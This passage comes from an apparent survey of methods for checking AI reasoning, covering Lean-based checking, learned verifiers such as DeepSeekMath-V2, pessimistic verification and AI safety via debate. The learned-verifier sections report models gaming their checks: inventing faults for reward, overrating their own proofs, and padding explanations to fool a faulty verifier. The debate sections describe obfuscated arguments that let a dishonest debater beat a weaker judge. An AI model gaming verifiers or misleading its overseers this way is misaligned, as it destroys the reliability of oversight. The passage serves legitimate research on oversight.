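One of the published examples also shows how little a local Lean result covers. A proof reached the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. Lean correctly verified that a isn't 4/3. Wang and colleagues then state in prose that the right value is 4/5, but it is 8/5, because doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives 30a = 48. The error in the prose doesn't affect the Lean proof, which establishes only that 4/3 is wrong.

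### Keeping the prose and borrowing the structure

Much research mathematics uses concepts that no formal library contains yet. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) keep such proofs in English but organise them like formal proofs. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. Modules may use each other's conclusions, but not in a circle. A language model then checks each module separately, assuming that the conclusions taken from other modules are correct, and a final step identifies which of the model's objections are serious.

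One example is an attempted solution to problem 6 of the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad. An early lemma shows that a set S can't contain both a nonzero number d and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if all the nonzero members of S had the same sign. But S could contain 1 and −2, which have different signs, without violating the early lemma. A reader can easily miss this error in a long proof. The rewritten version puts the original premise next to the step that misuses it, and the checker caught the error.

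The researchers compared this modular method with a model that judged the original proof directly. On 200 AI-written competition proofs, both found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. It also found more of the errors that authors had later corrected in 100 research papers. False alarms are hard to count in those papers, because an objection that doesn't match a known correction may be a real error that nobody had noticed.

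*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) is more restrictive about what a step may do. A language model rewrites a solution as a series of changes to a list of established statements. Each change needs one of three justifications: a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Other language models then judge whether the justification accounts for everything that changed. For instance, a step from ax = ay to x = y divides by a, so the judges should reject it unless the list already includes the statement that a isn't zero.

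Theoria either certifies an answer or leaves it uncertified. On 185 expert-level questions, it certified 105 answers, and 96 of them (91.4%) matched the answer key. Without any checking, 83.8% of the answers were right. But a much simpler method did as well. Saldivar and Slivinski asked a model to give each answer a confidence score and kept the 105 highest-scoring answers, of which 92.4% or 93.3% were correct, depending on the model.

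The structure helped more with unstated premises. The researchers had a model write 95 proofs with one planted error each. Theoria's judges caught 29 of the 32 unstated premises, while a single overall judgement caught 20. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. Saldivar and Slivinski's theory of the format implies this pattern, which makes the result more convincing, though planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

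Evidence for Theoria outside mathematics is thin. Of the 105 certified answers, 73 were in mathematics and only 3 in biology or medicine. The two authors also acknowledge that a misreading at the start, such as taking "at most" to mean "at least", can pass every later check. So can a word whose meaning shifts gradually over several steps. Because a language model judges each step, neither Theoria nor pseudo-formalisation can guarantee soundness the way a kernel does.

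### Letting a model supply the facts

Another design keeps the formal checker but limits the model to supplying facts. LeanGuard, a system built to find security flaws in software, works this way (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*).

Language models often call code safe too readily. Zhao and colleagues tested a plain model and two coding agents on a function from Linux's Bluetooth code that could use memory after the system had freed it. Each answered "safe" in all three of its runs, based on the mistaken assumption that releasing a lock meant the memory was still valid.

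In LeanGuard, a conventional program first lists the dangerous operations in the code and the checks that might protect them. A language model can add or remove items on this list, but it can't mark an operation as safe. Lean then checks whether each dangerous operation has a matching guard, such as a test that a pointer isn't null before the program uses it. If Lean finds no guard, the operation stays unresolved. It may still be safe, because the guard may be in another file, so a final component weighs Lean's result against the language model's assessment.

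The researchers tested LeanGuard on five kinds of flaw with three model set-ups. In all 15 combinations, it beat the strongest competing method on F1, a score that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. They repeated nine of the comparisons several times, and the gain was statistically significant in six. For double frees, where a program releases the same memory twice, the share of flaws found nearly doubled, from 21% to 41%, but the system still missed most of them.

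A Lean proof here is about a simplified model of the code. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The model counts a size check as a guard against this if the check names the same block, so the proof doesn't show that the limit in the check is correct.

The patent pipeline described earlier has a similar division of labour but a weaker result. To infringe a patent claim literally, a product must have every element of the claim. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* combines its model's match scores for these elements into a coverage figure between 0 and 100. Lean has verified that the figure lies in that range and equals the weighted average in its definition. The main correctness arguments for the other four analyses, including whether a company is free to sell a product, are informal sketches. The only case study uses an invented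 claim about a memory module, so its result can't be compared with a court decision, and its accuracy has not been measured.

Even if the match scores were perfectly accurate, their average wouldn't be a legal test for infringement, because a product that lacks one of ten equally weighted elements could score about 90 without literally infringing the claim.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to checking documents against an organisation's policies. It turns each policy into rules, and each rule into a combination of simple facts that counts as a violation. Policies often express a requirement through examples or preferred wording, so the system first rewrites each rule in terms of the effect the policy is meant to prevent. This step, which comes before the formal part, is the kind of interpretation lawyers argue about. When the system misses a violation, a language model revises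 the rule or the way the system extracts facts from the document. Each revision is another interpretation of the policy that somebody would have to check.

### What doesn't reach the checker

It is hard to compare how much of an argument each system can formalise, because the researchers count different things.

| System | What a program checks mechanically | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
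| VeriCoT, by Feng and colleagues | Every step that the translator can express as a formula | The system marks the step as untranslatable, and the chain fails |
| LeanSide, by Guo and colleagues | Every claim that the tool classes as an assertion | The tool accepts assumptions and restatements without checking them |
| FaithSieve, by Wang and colleagues | At most 31.5% of the small steps in the olympiad proofs | A language model judges them from the text |
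| Pseudo-formalisation, by Barkallah and colleagues | None of the reasoning | A language model checks every module |
| Theoria, by Saldivar and Slivinski | None of the reasoning | Language models judge every step, and the system declined 43% of answers |
| LeanGuard, by Zhao and colleagues | Whether each dangerous operation has a guard | Unguarded operations stay open until the final weighing |

Better tools could shrink some of these gaps as formal libraries grow and provers time out less often. Other gaps come from the way people reason outside mathematics, and a better translator wouldn't remove them.

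Many ordinary terms are vague. "Lives with" has unclear cases, but a formula has to treat it as either true or false of Charlie. An auditor can at least run the check under both readings. The vagueness doesn't matter if the conclusion follows either way, but if it follows under only one reading, someone has to argue for that reading.

Legal and medical rules also often have exceptions, and in the logic these checkers use, an exception can't override a rule. Suppose the regulation also says that married people don't qualify, and that Charlie is married. The two rules now contradict each other, so a proof from them is worthless. The translator can avoid this by limiting the first rule to unmarried children. But then, to prove that a child qualifies, the solver needs a premise that the child is unmarried, which the file may not mention. A benefits officer would usually assume this unless something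 suggested otherwise. Logicians have developed formal systems for such default assumptions, but someone still has to decide which defaults apply and which rule takes priority.

Much evidence is only probable. A doctor may say that sudden clubbing in an ex-smoker usually points to lung cancer. If the translator writes "always", the inference becomes valid but rests on a false premise. Treating likely premises as certain also hides how doubt accumulates. If an argument needs ten premises and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true could be as low as 50%, or about 60% if they are independent. A solver that takes all ten as given shows only that the conclusion follows from them. A program can calculate the probability instead, but someone has to supply the probability of each premise and say how the premises depend on each other.

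Experts may also disagree about the premises. Two doctors could reach opposite diagnoses by valid arguments, and a formal checker would accept both. The check is still useful because comparing the two lists of premises shows where the doctors disagree, and they can then look for a test or study that bears on that point.

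## Can a trained model check an argument that no formal verifier can?

Most arguments in ordinary language are never formally checked, or only in part, so someone has to read them and judge each step. A learned verifier is a trained model that does this. It takes a question and an argument and returns a judgement, which may be wrong. The modular checks in the previous section used general-purpose models for this, but developers can also train a model specifically to find faults. Most of the evidence comes from contest mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a step is right.

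### Three ways to train a verifier

The cheapest method scores only the final answer. Developers collect many solutions, label each by whether its answer matches the key, and train a model to predict the label. This needs no expert labour, but it teaches the model to approve any reasoning that reaches the correct answer. The explanation that wrongly ruled out fibrosis in the clubbing case would count as a good example.

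The second method scores each step. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI had people label individual steps in solutions to maths problems and trained a "process reward model" on the labels. Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd, later the same year, produced them automatically. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score depends on how often these attempts reach the known answer. If six of eight attempts reach it, the step might score 0.75.

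*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such scores measure whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. A false step can score well if later attempts repair it. The automatic method also can't label a proof, because a proof has no short final answer to compare with an answer key.

Developers now often train the model to write a critique before giving a score. Readers can see the model's objections in the critique, and the model can use more computation on difficult passages.

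### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learns to find faults

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs in prose and checks them itself, without Lean.

Training starts with the verifier. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives its own score. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

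The verifier can earn this reward without finding a real fault. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that gives it 0 but reports a nonexistent sign error still earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on reports that mathematicians had graded. It checks whether the faults in a report are real and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward is now its original reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing a fault lowers the reward.

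The average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But those grades came from the meta-verifier that also supplied the reward, so they are weaker evidence than grades from mathematicians would be. The meta-verifier also checks only the faults listed in the report and doesn't search the proof for ones the verifier missed.

The proof generator comes next. It writes a proof and then assesses it in the same format as the verifier. Shao and colleagues had found that a model asked to do both tends to call its proof correct even when the separate verifier easily finds faults. They therefore reward honest self-assessment:

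reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (agreement with that score) × (meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment)

Agreement is again 1 minus the difference between the two scores. A generator that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect gets 0. If it rates the proof worthless and accurately explains why, it gets 0.24. It gets the full reward of 1 if the verifier scores the proof 1 and the self-assessment agrees and earns full marks. The generator can therefore increase its reward by reporting failure, though the verifier still determines what counts as failure.

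As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. In the last two rounds, the system labelled these without human help. It ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check every reported fault. If enough confirmed reports gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the proof got 1. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. However, if the verifier misses a fault every time, the flawed proof gets a 1 and the next verifier learns to approve it.

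For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 reports on each. It picks the best-scoring proofs, revises them in response to the reports, and repeats this up to 16 times or until one proof passes all 64 checks. Experts then graded the results:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
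| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

Both olympiad results are at gold-medal level, and the model scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is less convincing, because DeepSeek used its own verifier for the grading.

The contests show that a learned verifier can guide a generator to correct proofs. The proofs of all 20 solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the four problems not fully solved, the model typically identified the real faults in its own work. But four problems gave the verifier few chances to accept a bad proof that the experts would notice, so the contests show much less about how often it accepts bad proofs.

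### How many wrong steps do verifiers catch?

A better test needs many flawed arguments in which experts have marked the errors. Pandit and colleagues built one from 80 recent contest problems. Three leading models from 2025 wrote 200 solutions, and experts spent more than 500 hours checking the 1,860 steps in them. They judged 42% of the steps to be wrong. A step counted as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or used a theorem without showing that the theorem applied.

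Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 models to mark the same steps. They scored each model by balanced F1, which combines the share of correct steps it accepted with the share of wrong steps it caught, and is low if either share is low. Marking steps by coin toss would score 50.

| Verifier (October 2025) | Balanced F1 on steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 |
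| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 |

The weakest critics failed by approving nearly every step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on an older benchmark for finding the first wrong step, but only 37.3 on the same task here. A verifier's score on easier problems can therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on harder ones.

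Barkallah and colleagues caught about 90% of the wrong steps in competition proofs from Hard2Verify. They used GPT-5.4 mini, a newer but small model, and counted a step as wrong if any of eight runs objected to it. The 90% figure isn't comparable with the balanced F1 scores because it leaves out false alarms. With eight runs on research papers, both their modular method and a plain judge still missed roughly 40% of the errors that the papers' authors later corrected.

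### How many accepted arguments are sound?

Even a verifier with good error rates can approve many bad arguments if most of the arguments it reads are bad. Suppose a model writes 1,000 arguments, of which 300 are sound. The verifier accepts 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones:

- It accepts 0.95 × 300 = 285 sound arguments.
- It accepts 0.10 × 700 = 70 unsound arguments.
- Of the 355 it accepts, 70 are unsound, which is about 20%.

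The proportion depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If only 30 of the 1,000 arguments were sound, the same verifier would accept about 28 sound arguments and 97 unsound ones, so more than three-quarters of its approvals would be mistakes. This matters most for research problems, where most attempts fail.

One remedy is to run the verifier several times and accept an argument only if it passes every time. The benefit depends on whether the passes make the same mistakes:

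| Checks | Sound accepted | Unsound accepted | Unsound share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 285 | 70 | 20% |
| Three independent passes | 257 | 0.7 | 0.3% |
| Three passes with identical errors | 285 | 70 | 20% |
| Three passes that all miss the same 7 bad arguments, otherwise independent | 257 | 7.5 | 3% |

If the three passes are independent, an unsound argument has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 chance of getting through, or one in a thousand. If they all miss the same arguments, the second and third passes catch nothing new. The last row shows a case in between, where seven of the 700 unsound arguments get past all three passes and the unsound share is about ten times as high as with full independence.

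### Rejecting a proof at the first fault

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested a rule that rejects a proof if any checking pass finds a fault. Their best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Checking smaller pieces makes the model look closely at details it might skim in a long proof.

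They tested it on 1,000 olympiad solutions, counting a solution as sound only if human graders had given it full marks. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier, the share of flawed solutions caught rose from about 66% to 81.6%, but the share of sound solutions wrongly rejected also rose, from 8.3% to 15.0%.

Majority voting had almost no effect in the same study, and Pandit and colleagues also found that it didn't help. If most passes miss an error, a majority vote won't catch it. Longer reasoning worked better in Pandit and colleagues' tests, raising gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6.

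Some of the rejections counted as false may be correct, because the human graders may have missed errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but human graders had given full marks. They judged that the model had found a critical error in 10 proofs and a minor error in 6, and that its objections to the other 4 were nonsense. For a much weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they judged 18 of 20 objections to be nonsense. They re-examined only cases where the verifier was stricter than the graders, so they could not find errors that both had missed.

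The method also improved problem solving. On the 2025 olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 when it answered directly and 22 when it could revise its proofs in response to the pessimistic checks. The second approach used more than seven times as many tokens.

### Do the passes share blind spots?

Huang and colleagues' figures suggest that repeated checks tend to miss the same errors. A single pass by GPT-5-mini missed about 34% of flawed proofs. In the version that checks a whole proof, its halves and its quarters, a given error lies in up to three of the passages. If three checks each independently missed the error 34% of the time, all three would miss it about 4% of the time. The actual miss rate was 18%. The estimate is rough, since some proofs were too short to divide twice, but the gap is large.

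Barkallah and colleagues found a similar pattern in 16 research-level proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. One pass by a plain GPT-5.5 judge found 54% of the errors, and further passes added almost nothing. Their modular method found 66% on the first pass and only 71% after further passes. The sample is small, but if the passes were independent, two passes by the plain judge would have found nearly 80%.

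Some proposals for auditing AI reasoning rely on several auditors making independent judgments. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) splits a chain of thought into segments, sends these to several programs, language models and people, and combines their votes. The calculated chance of a wrong overall result is very low, but the calculation assumes that the votes are independent. Votes from ten copies of one language model wouldn't be, and neither would votes from ten models that had learned the same misconception from similar training data.

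The generator and verifier can also miss the same errors, especially if they are the same model. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses one model for both jobs in its contest search, so a flaw that leads it to write a bad step could also lead it to approve that step. The evidence on self-checking is mixed. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot.

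A verifier from another developer could raise objections that repeating the same check would miss. A second model that argues against the first before a judge could also do this.

### Right verdicts with false reasoning in security

Outside mathematics, researchers have tested learned judges on explanations of software flaws. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program removes an entry from a cache. One function takes the entry out of an index but leaves its memory in place. An outdated comment says the function removes the entry. Further down, the program frees the entry's memory and then reads the entry's name for a log, which is a "use-after-free" flaw.

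A language model correctly reported a use-after-free flaw, but it relied on a comment in the code and concluded that the memory had already been freed, so it placed the flaw several lines too early. A second language model, acting as judge, made the same mistake and approved the explanation. A developer who followed this faulty argument would repair the wrong line, even though its conclusion that the flaw exists is correct.

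To see how common such errors are, two security experts read four models' explanations of 64 pairs of functions, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its patched version. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, whereas always answering "vulnerable" would have scored 50%. Between 19% and 34% of the responses relied on claims that nobody could check against the code provided. Sonnet 5 cited outside information, such as known vulnerability reports, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. These figures don't establish the statement in the paper's abstract that about 60% of correct verdicts involved fabricated or unverifiable claims.

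Hu and colleagues' system, VERA, asks the model to complete a structured reasoning record instead of writing free prose. The record has four parts:

1. The pointers and memory operations in the code.
2. The state of each pointer, such as allocated or freed, along each path through the program.
3. The types of flaw present.
4. The verdict.

Eight checks then look for different kinds of error. Most are conventional programs that compare the record with the source code or one part of the record with another. In the cache example, they find that the record omits the real freeing operations and has no basis for claiming that the earlier function frees the entry. Language models handle questions that need interpretation, such as whether the record relies on an unsupported assumption.

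VERA shows whether the record is accurate and consistent. It can't show that the model reached its verdict by the steps in the record, because the model wrote the record at the auditor's request.

### Testing the judge with planted errors

Nobody had marked the real errors in thousands of such records, so Hu and colleagues tested the checks by planting errors. They took records that had passed or raised only minor warnings and altered them, for example by reversing the order of two operations or changing the verdict to contradict the trace. They then counted how often the right check flagged the error.

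VERA's checks for undeclared paths, wrong state changes and contradictory verdicts caught every planted error, with false-alarm rates of at most 5%. Language-model judges given the same records did worse. GPT-4.1 caught between none and half of the wrong state changes, depending on the type of flaw. A Mistral model caught all of them but raised false alarms on up to 26% of the records in another check.

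Results within VERA also depended heavily on the choice of model. In its check for unsupported assumptions, the Mistral model caught 90% to 100% of the planted errors, while GPT-4.1 caught 20% to 47%, so an auditor who picked GPT-4.1 because it seemed capable would have missed most of them.

A test with planted errors measures only how well a checker catches the kinds of errors the tester thought to plant. Many of the errors planted in VERA's test closely match what its programs look for. For example, if someone inserts a reference to a path that the record never declares, a program that searches for undeclared paths will find it. A subtle misunderstanding of the code is harder to plant and to catch.

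Hu and colleagues also ran VERA on ordinary records from six models. Errors were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. Wrong state changes, for example, appeared in 39% of each group. The researchers conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. But the models may instead have made mistakes in filling out a long form, and those mistakes may have had little to do with how they chose a verdict. Experts would need to read a sample of the flagged records to find out.

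The same problem affects the paper's headline claim that VERA exposes 87% of the reasoning errors that a judge of free prose misses. The paper calculates this figure by assuming that VERA's own findings are correct, and no human confirmed them.

### What happens when a generator trains against the verifier

Training the generator can raise a verifier's error rate without changing the verifier, because it changes the arguments the verifier checks. Suppose again that the verifier accepts 10% of unsound arguments on average, but this could include one style that it accepts 90% of the time. If only 5% of unsound arguments use this style, it causes few errors. But training rewards the generator whenever an argument passes. If half of the unsound arguments come to use the style, the verifier will accept about 48% of unsound arguments. In the earlier example, with 300 sound arguments out of 1,000,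 more than half of the accepted arguments would now be unsound.

Measuring this effect requires knowing the true quality of every argument. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a task where a computer can calculate it. An access-control program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a computer can determine exactly which features matter to each decision. A small language model must explain a decision by citing the features that matter and leaving out the others.

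Training with the exact score raised the quality of the explanations from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 across two runs. The researchers then substituted a faulty verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Adding irrelevant features never makes an explanation fail this test, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. In one run, the faulty verifier's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667.

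A verifier that scored only the decision failed differently. The model already gave the right decision nearly every time, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps, and its explanations didn't improve.

The damage from padding was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and models. In all ten repeats, training with the faulty verifier produced lower quality than training on the exact score, but the gap was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers ruled out several explanations for the difference but did not find the cause. The models were small, and the researchers had built the faulty verifiers by hand. When they used a language model as the judge, quality reached 0.865, about as good as with the exact score. The experiment shows that training against a flawed verifier can make arguments worse, but not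 that this will happen with every learned verifier.

Selection can have the same effect without any training. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier chose among many candidate programs, and the researchers measured the true quality of its choices by running them. As the number of candidates grew, the verifier's score for its choice kept rising, but true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104. When the researchers instead selected programs by running them, quality rose steadily to 0.831 with 2,048 candidates. A larger search can find better answers, but it is also more likely to include a bad answer that a flawed verifier overrates and picks.

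Retraining the verifier on its own mistakes nearly doubled the quality of its choices, from 0.154 to 0.306. The researchers repeatedly ran the programs it rated highest and added the results to its training data. This worked because running a program shows whether the verifier was right. DeepSeekMath-V2 also retrains its verifier on difficult new proofs, but the system itself produced the labels in the final rounds. The experts' contest grades suggest that the verifier stayed reliable enough for those problems.

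### When a learned verifier is useful

The best reason to use learned verifiers is that they can find real faults in arguments that would otherwise get little scrutiny. When a strong model flags a step as faulty, a person can check that step without reading the whole argument, and Huang and colleagues' review suggests that many of the faults flagged this way are real. An approval gives the reader no specific claim to check, so it is safer to use a learned verifier to find faults than to certify that there are none.

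Checking might also be easier than solving, which would allow a verifier to keep up with a stronger generator. Pandit and colleagues found that models judged a larger share of steps correctly when checking their own solutions than they got right when writing them. But this is easy to achieve. If 60% of a solution's steps are correct, a verifier that approves every step will judge 60% of them correctly, and one that catches a few errors while raising fewer false alarms will do better.

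The case against relying on trained verifiers is stronger outside mathematics. Training one to judge medical or legal reasoning requires people to label good and bad arguments, and experts in those fields disagree more often than mathematicians do. Expert-written rubrics can make the standards more explicit, but the verifier still has to apply them correctly. A high score on olympiad proofs also doesn't show that a model would detect a false medical claim, such as one about digital clubbing.

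An auditor can measure some of this directly by taking explanations that doctors consider sound, planting a false medical claim in each, and counting how many the verifier catches. Doctors can also read a random sample of the explanations the verifier accepted. If they read 100 and find none unsound, probably fewer than 3% of all the accepted explanations are unsound. That estimate applies only to similar questions and to the current generator, so the auditor needs a new sample whenever developers train the generator further, especially if they train it against the same verifier.

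## Can debate let a weaker judge audit a stronger reasoner?

A learned verifier has to find the faults in an argument by itself. Debate gives that job to a second AI system, which argues against the first in front of a judge. The judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, only has to recognise a fault once the second system points it out. Researchers proposed debate for questions where the reasoner knows far more than anyone checking it. The theory behind it comes from a branch of computer science that studies how a weak checker can test a powerful machine.

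### Checking by asking questions

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He can test her claim without seeing any colour. He puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

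This is a small interactive proof, in which a limited checker questions a prover who knows more. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a checker can use such questioning to verify the result of any computation in a class called PSPACE. The memory these computations use grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, but they may take far too long for the checker to run.

Shamir's theorem covers only questions with exact mathematical definitions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem no longer applies once some steps depend on human judgement, such as how to read a clause in a contract. The paper shows that a checker can still verify long computations of this kind by questioning two competing provers.

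### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, so the judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. If Alice chose her strongest objection and it failed, her weaker ones would probably have failed too.

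Debate can let a weaker judge audit a stronger reasoner only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues make this their central claim, and say that only experiments can show whether it is true in a particular setting.

Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised version of debate. A judge who hears from only one system can settle problems in a class called NP, where anyone with the right evidence can check the answer quickly. With two debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger. The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, which may need unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes about the final statement. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve as much.

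Irving and colleagues' first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole digit, and the judge, a classifier, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59% to 89%. A debater could pick misleading pixels but couldn't forge one, and they stress that debate needs evidence that can't be forged.

### A dispute over 1,000 steps

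This invented example uses Irving and colleagues' method. Alice has calculated how much morphine a hospital should have left after 1,000 deliveries and withdrawals. Bob says her final figure is wrong. The judge has the hospital's log but only has time to check one entry.

1. Alice states the stock after entry 500. Bob agrees with this figure, so the mistake must be in entries 501 to 1,000.
2. Alice states the stock after entry 750. Bob disagrees, so they now argue about entries 501 to 750.
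3. Alice states the stock after entry 625. Bob agrees, which leaves entries 626 to 750.
4. They continue in the same way. The disputed stretch shrinks from 1,000 entries to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.

After ten rounds, the dispute is about a single entry, say number 637. Both sides accept the stock after entry 636 but disagree about the stock after 637. The judge looks up the entry, does one sum and knows who is right.

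Alice can't hide a wrong final figure by lying about the figures in between, because whatever she says about the midpoint, at least one half of the disputed stretch contains a false step. If her figure is right and Bob is lying, he ends up disputing a correct sum. A million entries would take only about 20 rounds.

The method needs steps that the judge can check in isolation. The morphine calculation has such steps because one number, the current stock, sums up everything that came before. A medical or legal argument often has no such summary, because a single step can depend on facts scattered throughout the file. Debate can still help when the fault is a single false claim. In the clubbing case, a critic could point to the claim that fibrosis isn't usually associated with clubbing, and the judge could check it in a medical textbook. But the judge can't settle some disputes, such as how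 likely a disease is in a particular patient, by inspecting any one step.

Bob must also be able to find the flaw. He can do so here because he can redo the whole calculation, but in a harder case he might know the conclusion is wrong without knowing why.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems. They closed several loopholes in the rules but couldn't stop one tactic used by dishonest debaters, which *Debate update* calls the obfuscated argument. The argument is long and contains a few false steps, and neither debater knows where they are.

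They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. In an adapted version of the example, Alice claims that the number is prime. If she were wrong, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the candidates up to that point into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factor is. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose in two, and he has to guess again. Eventually the judge checks a single candidate, which almost certainly isn't a factor, and Alice wins.

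The same could happen with 1,000 steps. If Bob knew that exactly one was false but had no idea which, he would have to choose at random and lose 999 debates in 1,000.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice. Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so his failure to find one proves little. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports their answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough plausible false ones to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano say they could build such an argument for every physics question they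 had studied.

A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest experts need long arguments too. An expert may know an answer from experience or through concepts a layperson lacks, and must then build a longer argument for the judge. That argument isn't how the expert reached the answer. An AI debater could be in the same position, so even a well-judged debate doesn't audit how the AI reached its answer.

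### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument gets. An honest debater needs only moderate computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

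Human judgement varies, so another version uses probabilities. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because its methods are flawed. She estimates that 75% of people would agree. If Bob objects, a group of people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%. Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long argument, so the theorem assumes a limit on how sensitive the final answer is to them. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of that sensitivity.

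The researchers also proved a version of this theorem in Lean. It differs from the paper's version in some details, such as the source of random numbers, and the researchers recommend trusting the Lean constants if in doubt.

The main restriction is that somebody must be able to write the human-checkable argument in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when people consistently misjudge certain kinds of steps.

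### Betting on the parts of an argument

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate that keeps the argument short and doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks one claim and bets on whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

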